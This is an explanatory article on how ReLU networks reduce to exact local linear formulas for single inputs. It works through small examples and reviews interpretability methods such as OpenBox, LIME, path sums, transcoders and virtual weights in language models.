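# Activation Patterns and Local Linear Regions as Explanations of Single Neural Network Predictions

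## How a neural network processes one input

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel and returns a score for each kind of object. A language model takes a text and returns a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The network computes its output with multiplications and additions, many billions of them in large models, which is too many for anyone to follow by inspection. Explaining a single prediction means describing those operations in a way that a person can follow and that is accurate for that input.

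In one common family of networks, the only nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For any one input, the whole computation in such a network reduces to a single linear formula, which multiplies each input number by a coefficient, adds up the results, and adds a constant. (Mathematicians would call the formula "affine" because of the constant, but "linear" is the usual term in the literature on networks.) The formula gives the network's exact output for that input and for every other input that switches the same units on and off. Inputs that produce a different on/off pattern have a different formula.

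### Weights, neurons and gates

A network consists of layers of neurons, also called units. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds another number, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, usually written z. Training adjusts the weights and biases over many examples. After training they are fixed, so the network uses the same weights and biases for every input.

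If neurons did nothing else, there would be no point in stacking layers, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. So each neuron in the hidden layers, the ones between input and output, passes its pre-activation through a nonlinear function. ReLU is about the simplest choice: max(0, z). A positive pre-activation goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. The same step can also take the form of a multiplication. The neuron multiplies z by a gate, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. (At exactly zero the output is zero either way, and the value of the gate is a matter of convention.)

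The last layer normally has no ReLU. In a classifier, its outputs are the logits, one raw score per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Logits of 2 and 0 become about 88% and 12%, and logits of 7 and 5 give the same probabilities because only the differences between logits matter. Softmax is not linear, so the linear formula describes the logits and not the probabilities.

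A network with one hidden neuron can show how gates work. Suppose the network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the neuron's pre-activation is z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. The output layer multiplies the neuron's output by 3 and adds 4. For the input (3, 1), the pre-activation is 4, the gate is 1, and the network returns 3 × 4 + 4 = 16. Whenever the gate is 1, the network computes 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, which also gives 16 for this input. For the input (1, 3), the pre-activation is −2, the gate is 0, and the network returns 4, as it does for every input that sets the gate to 0. The line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1 divides the input plane into two regions, with one formula for each.

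The activation pattern is the list of all the neurons' gate values for one input. Once the pattern is known, removing every neuron whose gate is 0 leaves only weighted sums, which combine into one formula. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011), which did much to popularise ReLU, explains that the input determines which neurons are active and that the output is linear in the input as long as this set stays the same. A large enough change in the input changes the set abruptly. The paper also notes that around half of the hidden units output exactly zero in a network with newly initialised random weights.

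The weights are the same for every input, but the input determines which of them contribute to the output. A weight on a connection out of a switched-off neuron multiplies zero, so it adds nothing. A weight on a connection into that neuron affects the output only by helping to switch the neuron off. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) splits the process into two steps, a highly nonlinear one that selects the "active submodel" and a second one that is plain matrix multiplication. This split describes the computation after the fact, because the gates in the third layer depend on the outputs of the second. The only general way to find an input's activation pattern is to run the network on it.

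A network can therefore be described in two ways. A static description comes from the weights alone and is the same for every input, while a per-input explanation covers what the network computed for one input. Income tax has a similar distinction. The tax code contains every rate, threshold and exemption, and is the same for everybody. One person's tax bill shows how the few rules that applied to that person added up to the amount due. Calculating the bill requires the person's income as well as the code, and one bill is not enough to reconstruct the code. Within a tax bracket, the bill follows a linear formula, which stops holding at the next threshold.

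### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, which have gates of the kind just described and several other parts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the standard version in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

**Embeddings.** A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, it stores an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. The transformer first looks up the embedding of each token in the input.

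Each position in the text has a vector, called the **residual stream**, that starts as the embedding. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use to exchange information and that does no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

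**Attention.** Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For the current position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix and adds the results in proportion to the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing where information comes from and choosing what gets copied are separable operations, handled by different sets of matrices. The model computes attention weights afresh for every input, so they are not weights in the sense used above.

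An **MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer**, sometimes called a feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, then multiplies by a second matrix. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. With ReLU as the nonlinear function, it is a small network of the kind described above. Many language models instead use a smooth relative of ReLU such as GELU, whose gate can take any value between 0 and 1.

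**Normalization.** Modern transformers rescale the residual stream vector before each attention or MLP layer. The usual method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, a variant used in Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Both divisors depend on the input.

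Finally, another matrix turns the final vector into a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into the probabilities from which the model draws the next token. An input therefore affects how a transformer computes in at least three places: the gates, the attention weights and the normalization divisors. The on/off pattern of the neurons is no longer enough to get a linear formula, so methods such as attribution graphs, which trace the effects that lead to one output, have to hold other quantities constant too.

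### Three questions about one prediction

"Why did the network give this output?" can mean quite different things, and the one-neuron network above is enough to show how they differ.

An explanation of a prediction can be a record of the computation that produced it. For the input (1, 3), the complete record is that the hidden neuron was off and the output of 4 came entirely from the output layer's bias. In a ReLU network of any size, the activation pattern and the linear formula together form the same kind of record, though it may be far too long for anyone to read.

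It can also mean "which parts of the input produced the number?" For the input (3, 1), the formula 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 suggests that x₁ contributed 18, x₂ contributed −3 and the constant contributed 1, which add up to 16. A score for how much an input or an internal unit contributed to an output is called an attribution. The arithmetic is exact, but the scores depend on where the zero point of each input's scale is set, and nothing inside the network determines which zero point is right. If x₁ were a temperature, for example, we could move the zero point of its scale and adjust the network to return the same outputs as before, but part of the 18 would move from x₁ to the constant.

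It can also mean asking what would happen if the input changed. At the earlier input (1, 3), the formula is the constant 4. Its coefficient for x₁ is zero, so under the formula, changing x₁ makes no difference. That is correct as long as x₁ stays below 2. But if x₁ rises to 3, the pre-activation becomes 2, the neuron switches on and the network returns 10. The formula is correct for the computation at (1, 3) and for small changes to that input, but it gives the wrong output for this larger change.

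Standard methods for explaining language models differ in similar ways. In the survey by Ferrando and colleagues, the gradient (the rate at which an output changes as each input number changes) measures sensitivity. Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much each input number contributes to the output. A third group of methods deletes a token or adds noise, runs the model again and measures how much the prediction changes. These methods can disagree. At (1, 3), the gradient and the gradient times the input are both zero, but a large enough change in x₁ more than doubles the output.

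An explanation can be entirely right on one question and misleading on another, so it makes sense to sort the evidence on per-input explanations by the question it addresses: which computation ran, what contributed to the output, or what would have happened otherwise. A proof that a formula matches the network exactly establishes which computation ran, but not what contributed to the output. It establishes what would have happened otherwise only for inputs with the same activation pattern.

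### From counting regions to explaining predictions

The people who first worked out the theory of these formulas mostly wanted to know why deep networks do better than shallow ones. The number of linear pieces in a function is a natural measure of its complexity. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) studied this number for ReLU networks. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) improved on that work in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showing that the largest possible number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers. They defined a linear region as a largest connected set of inputs on which the function is linear.

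An appendix to the 2014 paper already contains the formula for a single input. Montúfar and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to recognise expressions in photographs of faces. For a given photograph, they recorded which units were on in each layer, set the weights of the other units to zero, and multiplied the weight matrices together. This gave each unit one coefficient per pixel, so they could display any unit's coefficients as a picture. They wanted to see what units in the higher layers respond to, and in particular which differences between faces leave a unit's output unchanged. They did not present the pictures as explanations of the network's prediction for a photograph.

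In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) still studied what networks can express, but focused on neurons switching on and off rather than on the regions. They defined the activation pattern of a ReLU network as a string with a 0 or a 1 for every neuron, and used the number of patterns that occur as a measure of complexity. They also counted the points at which some neuron switches as the input moves along a path.

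The formula itself came to be used as an explanation in 2018, when Chu, Hu and colleagues published *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. They objected that existing methods gave no guarantee of describing what a network really does. These methods included LIME, a popular method that alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the network's responses. Their own method, OpenBox, computes the network's linear formula for the input and presents the coefficients as the explanation of the classification.

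*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) extracts rules from the regions of networks that control autonomous systems. The usual alternative is to train a simpler, less accurate model to imitate the network. In *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) study activation patterns as mathematical objects and ask, among other things, when a small change to the weights leaves the set of patterns unchanged. They prove that, for networks without biases, this holds for all weights outside a set of measure zero.

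## Turning the network into one linear formula for one input

Finding the formula for an input takes three steps: run the network on it, write down the value of every gate, and redo the algebra with those values fixed. The algebra is no harder than multiplying out brackets, although matrices help when there are several layers.

### The derivation

Take a network with two hidden layers and call its input x. The first layer has a matrix of weights W₁ and a list of biases b₁, so its pre-activations are W₁x + b₁. A matrix can do the work of ReLU. Put the gates for this input along the diagonal of a matrix D₁, with zeros everywhere else, and D₁ multiplies each pre-activation by its own gate. The first layer's output is then D₁(W₁x + b₁). The second layer treats that result in the same way, and the output layer, which has no ReLU, gives

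y = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Multiplying out the brackets separates the part that multiplies x from the part that does not:

coefficients = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

constant = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for any number of layers. Each extra layer puts another weight matrix and gate matrix into the product and adds a bias term to the constant. If the network has several outputs, the coefficients form a matrix with one row per output.

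D₁ and D₂ hold the gates of one input, so the formula applies only to inputs with the same gates. Those inputs form a region with flat sides, because each hidden pre-activation is a linear formula inside the region and has to keep its sign.

### A network small enough to work by hand

This network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output:

z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2

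a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

u₁ = 2a₁ − a₂ + 1 and u₂ = a₂ − a₁ − 1

y = ReLU(u₁) + 3 ReLU(u₂)

Here is what it computes for two inputs that differ only in x₂.

| | A = (3, 1) | B = (3, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| z₁, z₂ | 2, 2 | 1.2, 2.8 |
| u₁, u₂ | 3, −1 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Gates (z₁, z₂, u₁, u₂) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Formula | y = x₁ − 3x₂ + 3 | y = x₁ + 3x₂ − 6 |
| Output | 3 | 2.4 |

At A, both first-layer gates are 1, so a₁ and a₂ equal z₁ and z₂. The last neuron is off, so y = u₁. Substituting gives 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + 1, which simplifies to x₁ − 3x₂ + 3.

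Multiplying the matrices gives the same answer. The output weights are (1, 3), and D₂ turns them into (1, 0). Multiplying by W₂, whose rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 1), gives (2, −1), which D₁ leaves unchanged. Multiplying by W₁, whose rows are (1, −1) and (1, 1), then gives the two coefficients, (1, −3). The constant gets 2 from multiplying (2, −1) by the first layer's biases, (0, −2), and 1 from the bias of u₁.

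At B, the last neuron is also on. Its pre-activation is u₂ = 2x₂ − 3. The output layer multiplies this by 3, which adds 6x₂ − 9 to the formula and makes it x₁ + 3x₂ − 6.

The coefficient of x₂ has changed from −3 to +3, although the weights are the same and the two inputs are close together. Starting from A, raising x₂ lowers the output until x₂ reaches 1.5, where the last neuron switches on and further increases in x₂ raise the output. Both formulas give an output of 1.5 at that point, so the output does not jump. At B, however, A's formula gives 0.6, while the network's output is 2.4. In this network, whether raising x₂ increases or decreases the output depends on the region.

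### The coefficients are the gradient

Around A there is a small neighbourhood in which no gate changes, and in that neighbourhood the output is exactly x₁ − 3x₂ + 3. The gradient at A is therefore 1 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, the same as the coefficients. The argument works for any ReLU network and any input at which no pre-activation is exactly zero. (At exactly zero the output can have a kink, in which case it has no gradient and software returns one by convention.)

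So getting the formula takes no special software. Training already uses backpropagation, which computes gradients by working from the output back to the input, multiplying by each layer's weights and gates. One backward pass gives all the coefficients for one output. The constant is the output minus the sum of each coefficient times its input value. At A, that is 3 − (1 × 3 − 3 × 1) = 3.

The order of multiplication affects how much computation is needed. OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, works from the input end. For one of their image classifiers, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons, and 2 outputs, their expressions for the number of multiplications give 6,288 to find the activation pattern and another 15,700 to find the formulas. The second number grows quickly in wider networks because working from the input end carries a coefficient for each of the 784 pixels through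 every later layer. But it also gives a formula for every hidden pre-activation, which OpenBox needs to find the edges of the region. Backpropagation carries only one number per neuron for each output, so it takes about as much computation as running the network once or twice more.

### Leaky ReLU, convolution and max-pooling

The derivation works for any piecewise linear activation function, and Chu and colleagues prove it in that general form. The slope of the piece a neuron is on replaces its gate on the diagonal, and any intercept goes into the constant.

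Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies a negative pre-activation by a small number instead of setting it to zero. If that number were 0.1 in the network above, the gates at A would be 1, 1, 1 and 0.1. The formula would be x₁ − 2.4x₂ + 2.1 and the output 2.7. The method is the same, but no neuron drops out of the formula.

A convolution computes a weighted sum at every position of an image or a text, using the same small set of weights each time. It can therefore be written as a matrix in which each row contains these weights and zeros elsewhere. This matrix goes into the product like any other weight matrix.

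Max-pooling takes several numbers and passes on the largest. Which one is largest depends on the input, so its position plays the same role as a gate. Once we know that position, the layer becomes a matrix with a single 1 in each row, in the column of the largest number. If the example network ended with max(u₁, u₂), that matrix at A would be the row (1, 0). The network's pattern then has to include these positions as well as the gates.

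*Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) traces the local linear formula back to words in the input. Its network classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Each of the network's 150 filters scores every phrase of one, two or three words in the review, and max-pooling keeps each filter's highest score. A small ReLU network with 30 hidden neurons turns the 150 scores into a prediction. For a given review, the local linear formula gives each filter a coefficient and max-pooling identifies the phrase that produced the filter's score, so the explanation is a list of phrases with weights.

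The classifier used 621 different formulas. Adding a penalty on large weights during training cut this to 25 and then, with a stronger penalty, to six, while accuracy on new reviews stayed at about 90.7%. Three of the six formulas covered a single test review each, so the other three covered nearly all the test reviews.

### OpenBox

OpenBox applies the derivation to a whole training set. It runs the network on each training example and records the activation pattern. Only if the pattern is new does it compute the formula and the inequalities that bound the region, and store them together. It also adds entries for later inputs with new patterns.

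An explanation then has two parts. The coefficients for a class show which inputs raise or lower its score, and the inequalities show why this formula applied rather than another. (The rule-extraction method in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* starts from the same two items and searches outward through neighbouring regions until the decision changes.)

Chu and colleagues first tried this on 20,000 points in a plane, using a network with 22 hidden neurons. That many neurons could have 2²² patterns, or about 4.2 million, but the data produced 266. They attribute this to correlation between neurons, since the states of later neurons depend heavily on those of earlier ones. Geometry also limits the number. Each of the four neurons in the first layer divides the plane along a line, and four lines can cut a plane into at most 11 pieces, so at least 5 of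 that layer's 16 patterns cannot occur.

The more interesting tests used small grey photographs of clothing. One network distinguished ankle boots from bags, which is easy, and another distinguished coats from pullovers, which is harder. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the method used for comparison. LIME explains a network's prediction for an image by fitting a linear model to the network's responses to altered copies of that image.

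On 600 test images from each pair, the predictions of OpenBox's formulas always matched the network's. The predictions of LIME's linear models differed somewhat from the network's for boots and bags and greatly for coats and pullovers. Some of the probabilities they predicted were below 0 or above 1. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, LIME fits a linear function to probabilities, and a linear function can return any number. Fitting to the logits would solve this, but the coefficients would then describe changes in the logits, not the probabilities.

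The algebra guarantees that the exact formula matches the network's output perfectly, so the experiment mainly shows that the code has no bugs. Matching at one input is also easy, since a formula with every coefficient zero and the constant set to the network's output would match there without explaining anything. The exact formula's advantage is that it also matches the network at every other input in the region. LIME, however, also works on models whose weights are unavailable or that have no linear regions.

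The second test measured consistency, or whether similar images get similar explanations. Chu and colleagues compared each image's coefficients with those of its nearest neighbour. In about half of the cases, both images fell in the same region, so their coefficients were identical. In the rest, they fell in different regions and their coefficients could differ. LIME's explanations were less similar throughout. LIME draws a new set of altered copies for each image, so it never treats two images in exactly the same way.

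They also tried setting the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero. Zeroing the pixels with OpenBox's largest coefficients changed the predictions more than zeroing the same number chosen by LIME's, particularly for boots and bags. The network's probabilities for those images were mostly very close to 0 or 1, so altering an image barely changed them and left LIME little variation from which to estimate its coefficients.

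The coefficients are not always easy to interpret. An image with 784 pixels has 784 coefficients per class, which one can display as a picture. The pictures for boots and bags clearly highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot and the upper left corner of the bag. The pictures for coats and pullovers were too cluttered to show which features the network was using, even though the formula was just as exact.

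The remedy was to train the network with a constraint that keeps weights from being negative and a penalty that pushes many of them to zero. The pictures then highlighted the collar and chest of the coat and the shoulders of the pullover, and test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. This doesn't help someone who has to explain the original network, because the training produces a different one.

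The constrained networks were also very nearly linear. For coats and pullovers, one formula covered 7,874 of the 8,000 training images and classified 89.4% of them correctly. Applied to all 8,000 images, that formula would still get at least 88% right, while ordinary logistic regression, which also fits one linear formula, got only 84.7%. So a better linear classifier for the whole set existed than the one logistic regression found. These results do not really support Chu and colleagues' suggestion that the network sets aside a few awkward images so that a linear formula can separate the rest.

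All of these networks were tiny, even for 2018, and the image classifiers had ten hidden neurons each. A network that small has few possible activation patterns, which makes it easy for many images to share a formula.

### Unwrapping larger networks

Sudjianto and colleagues, several of whom worked at the bank Wells Fargo, wanted these formulas because banks have to show regulators that a credit model makes sense, for instance that a better credit score lowers the predicted risk of default. This is easy to check in a linear model but hard in a network. Their Python toolkit, Aletheia, "unwraps" a trained network into the formulas that the network applies to its training data. It then plots the coefficients and reports how many training examples each formula covers.

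Those counts are the most useful result in the paper. A network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons, trained on about 7,900 credit records, used 7,423 different formulas, nearly one per record. In 98.2% of the regions, all the training examples had the same outcome, often because the region contained only one. In a smaller network trained on Boston house prices, 52.9% of the regions contained a single house.

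Sudjianto and colleagues call the formulas in such small regions unreliable. Each formula is still exactly what the network computes in its region, but its coefficients may not reflect anything in the data, since one example cannot determine 35 coefficients. The formula may therefore be a poor guide to credit risk.

The toolkit merges neighbouring regions with similar coefficients and fits a new linear model to the data in each merged group. On the credit records, this usually left only one or two groups, and over 100 repetitions the merged models did slightly better than the networks on new data. In the run shown in detail, only one group remained, so plain logistic regression would have been enough for that problem.

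A case study on home loans used a network with ten hidden neurons. Merging reduced its 62 regions to three and again improved predictions slightly. In the largest group, with about 85% of the loans, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value mattered most. In a second group, where nine in ten borrowers defaulted, the most important input was whether the borrower was already behind on payments.

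A regulator can use that sort of account. But merging refits the models to the data, so the three new models describe the borrowers and no longer the original network. That is fine if the bank deploys the merged models, but if it keeps the network and shows the regulator the merged models, it is explaining one model with another, which the exact formulas were supposed to avoid.

In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) go further in the same direction, arguing that exact activation patterns can be almost unique to each example, which makes explanations hard to compare. REALM trains a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the deep one, sorts its activation patterns into a limited number of groups, and fits a linear model to each group. On three tabular datasets, it was more accurate than the other interpretable models tested but less accurate than ordinary networks. It needed 150 groups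 for the California house price data, which leaves a lot of formulas to read.

### What 2026 work adds

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) keep the exact formula and compute it afresh for each input. Their method, Re3, multiplies the masked weight matrices together as above. For one input, this is essentially the same calculation that OpenBox does. The authors contrast the two methods by describing OpenBox as enumerating every region, but its published algorithm visits only the regions that its examples fall in. Re3 mostly adds diagrams of how the inputs flow through the active neurons, counts of regions, and comparisons with other methods.

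To compare the methods' stability, Barua and colleagues explained 15 test examples from each of five data sets 50 times, changing only the random seed. Re3 gave the same answer every time because nothing in it is random. On a data set of spam emails with 57 inputs, LIME's rankings of the inputs had an average correlation of only 0.09 between runs. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory, averaged 0.51. Barua and colleagues also treat agreement between Re3's average rankings and those of LIME and SHAP as evidence that Re3 is right. This is hard to accept for LIME on the spam data, where its own rankings hardly agree from one run to the next.

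Re3 also reports contributions to the predicted probability, but its claim of exactness goes too far here. It multiplies each contribution to the logits by the slope of softmax at the current logits. Because softmax is curved, this is accurate only for very small contributions. For example, logits of 2 and 0 again give the first class a probability of about 88%. If that class's whole logit comes from one input, Re3 calculates the input's contribution as 21 percentage points, but removing the input would lower the probability to 50%, a drop of 38 points.

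The tabular networks had between 8 and 28 hidden neurons. For images, Barua and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network that took the raw pixels had nearly one region per image, with 9,921 to 9,996 regions depending on its depth. They also tried putting convolutional layers first and applying Re3 only to the layers after them. This gave 3,227 to 6,623 regions, but the formulas used 128 internal features instead of pixels, and a feature's coefficient means little until someone works out what the feature responds to. With ReLU and max-pooling in the convolutional layers, the derivation could have continued down to the pixels.

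The same local formula also appears in work with other aims. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) ask whether a decision about a person depended on biased labels in the training data. They look for a few training labels that, if flipped before retraining, would reverse the decision. Retraining on every possible combination would take too long, so they need a good guess at which labels matter.

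They argue that a ReLU network is linear around any one person, so labels that matter in a linear regression should matter here too. They leave the constant out of the local formula, so it isn't an exact explanation. At A in the example network, it would give 0 instead of 3. But they use the formula only to justify the approach. The ranking comes from a separate linear regression on the training data, combined with a score for how closely each training example's activation pattern matches the person's.

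The method of Kim and colleagues works well as a way of guessing. In a data set of German credit applicants, exhaustive search found 38 people whose outcome could be reversed by flipping a single training label. The method found such a label for all 38, while random choice found one for 17 and picking the most similar training examples by ordinary distance found one for 15.

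## What the weights alone say, and what only an input can settle

The matrix product in the last section mixes weights and gates. Writing it as a sum over paths through the network separates the weights, which are the same for every input, from the gates, which are known only after the network has run on a given input.

### The output as a sum over paths

A path starts at one of the inputs, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer, and ends at the output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, show that for a ReLU network without biases,

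output = sum over all paths of (input at the start) × (product of gates) × (product of weights)

The product of gates is 1 if every neuron on the path is on, and 0 otherwise. To account for biases, *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) adds paths that start at a hidden neuron, with the neuron's bias as the first factor and 1 as the input. Its version also covers max-pooling and connections that skip layers, but not attention.

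In the example network, four paths lead from x₂ to the output.

| Path | Product of weights | Product of gates at A | Added to the coefficient at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ → z₁ → u₁ → y | (−1) × 2 × 1 = −2 | 1 | −2 |
| x₂ → z₂ → u₁ → y | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 | 1 | −1 |
| x₂ → z₁ → u₂ → y | (−1) × (−1) × 3 = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ → z₂ → u₂ → y | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | | −3 |

Multiplying the weight matrices and ignoring the gates gives x₂ a coefficient of +3. That is correct at B, where every neuron is on. At A the last neuron is off, which removes both paths through u₂, so the true coefficient is −3.

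The weights alone still limit the coefficients that any input can produce. A gate can only keep a path or remove it, so no input can give x₂ a coefficient below −3 or above 6. The input (3.5, 2.5) turns off u₁ and leaves the other three neurons on, which gives a coefficient of 6. Such bounds are unlikely to be much use in bigger networks. One of the networks that Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained on handwritten digits has 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 neurons. For a single output, it has about 150,000 weights but 210 billion paths, and with so many positive and negative products, the range of possible coefficients is enormous.

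Path products correct the mistake of judging a weight's importance by its size. As Gonon and colleagues explain, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. The product along each path also stays the same, even though the individual weights change.

The separation is also less clean than it looks in the formula, because the gates themselves depend on the weights. Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a network, recorded its gates for each image, and trained a second network from scratch that used the recorded gates instead of its own. The second network classified 79.7% of the test images correctly, against 80.3% for an ordinary network. With gates from an untrained network, the figure was about 67%.

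They conclude that almost all the useful information is in the gates. But those gates came from running the first trained network, so the information was in that network's weights too. I would take the result only as evidence that the gates are much more than a minor correction to what the weights do.

### Transcoders

Paths through individual neurons are not much help in a language model, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. A recognisable feature of the text usually corresponds to a mixture of many neurons. Working out how a feature before an MLP layer affects one after it would require going through thousands of neurons, each with its own gate.

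Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, a ReLU layer with many more units. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's, plus a penalty on the total activation, so that only a few units are on for any one token. Each unit is a feature with an encoder vector and a decoder vector. Its pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, plus a bias. It adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream.

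The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is then

contribution = (activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The dot product comes from the weights, so it is the same for every text. If it is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 2 to the later feature's pre-activation when its own activation is 4, and nothing when it is off. The original MLP layer can't be split this way into a fixed part and a part that depends on the text, because the effect of one feature on another depends on the layer's gradient, which changes from text to text.

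The input also determines whether the later feature switches on, because that depends on the sum of everything that feeds into it. When an effect travels from one token to another through an attention head, the formula also includes the attention weight, which depends on the input text.

Dunefsky and colleagues give a good example of why the static factor is useful. Suppose an experiment on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature. No amount of work on that text alone can show whether a feature for English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether there are texts where the Polish-surname feature is on and the later one stays off. Averaging over many texts gives a more general picture but obscures what mattered in any particular one.

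We can answer much of the question about English surnames from the dot products, which show how strongly each earlier feature, when active, would raise or lower the later one. The question about exceptions is harder, because other parts of a text may lower the later feature, and we can't tell from the weights which combinations of features occur in real text.

The same calculation works for tokens. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary ranks the tokens that would activate it most directly, without running any text through the model. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". This looks like a feature for Polish and similar surnames.

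The dot products describe the transcoder, so they apply to the model only as far as the transcoder imitates it well. The transcoder's features seem reasonably readable. In a blind rating, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random features from a transcoder and in 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that finds features in a layer's activations without modelling how the layer computes.

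### Virtual weights and interference

The decoder–encoder dot product is a virtual weight, a direct connection between two units that the model does not store but that can be computed from its matrices. A complete table of virtual weights seems to be what a static description needs.

There are far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. If three unrelated features share a two-dimensional stream, spacing their vectors evenly puts them 120 degrees apart, and with vectors of length 1, every pair has a dot product of −0.5. All three features then have sizeable connections to each other only because there are too few dimensions. This crowding is usually called superposition, and virtual weights that result from it and do nothing useful are called interference.

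The connection between two features can be very large without ever affecting an output, if the two are never active together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. The paper uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can add to the outputs of its own MLP layer and all later ones. The virtual weight between two features is therefore the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between. One feature raises the scores of game names, but many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no obvious relation to games.

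Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference in a model small enough to score every connection. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalization so that each connection through the residual stream is a fixed product of matrices. After fitting a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP layer, they multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

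They then scored the virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it, averaged over about 537 million tokens of training text. Its helpfulness is how much worse the predictions get without it, and is negative if they improve. Helpfulness is the better measure of whether a weight is useful, but it takes a lot of computation for most kinds of weight, so they measured it on samples.

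The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN". The largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to the logits raises the score of "utions". In the training text "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this weight has there makes the prediction worse. It does little damage, because other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to keep it improbable. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both of which are sensible.

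Large weights are not always misleading, though. A feature for Chinese text has its largest virtual weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

Another feature would have been hard to understand from its weights. It is active at line breaks inside repetitive lists of declarations in program code. Its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, but they are misleading, because position also affects the feature through attention and the two effects nearly cancel. The weight from the newline token is small. The feature gets most of its useful input from earlier tokens through attention, and that input is similar at newlines and at other whitespace. Strongly negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep the feature mostly off there.

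Across the whole model, most virtual weights have almost no effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a rise of 0.01 means about 1% less probability on a typical token. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones raised the loss much more.

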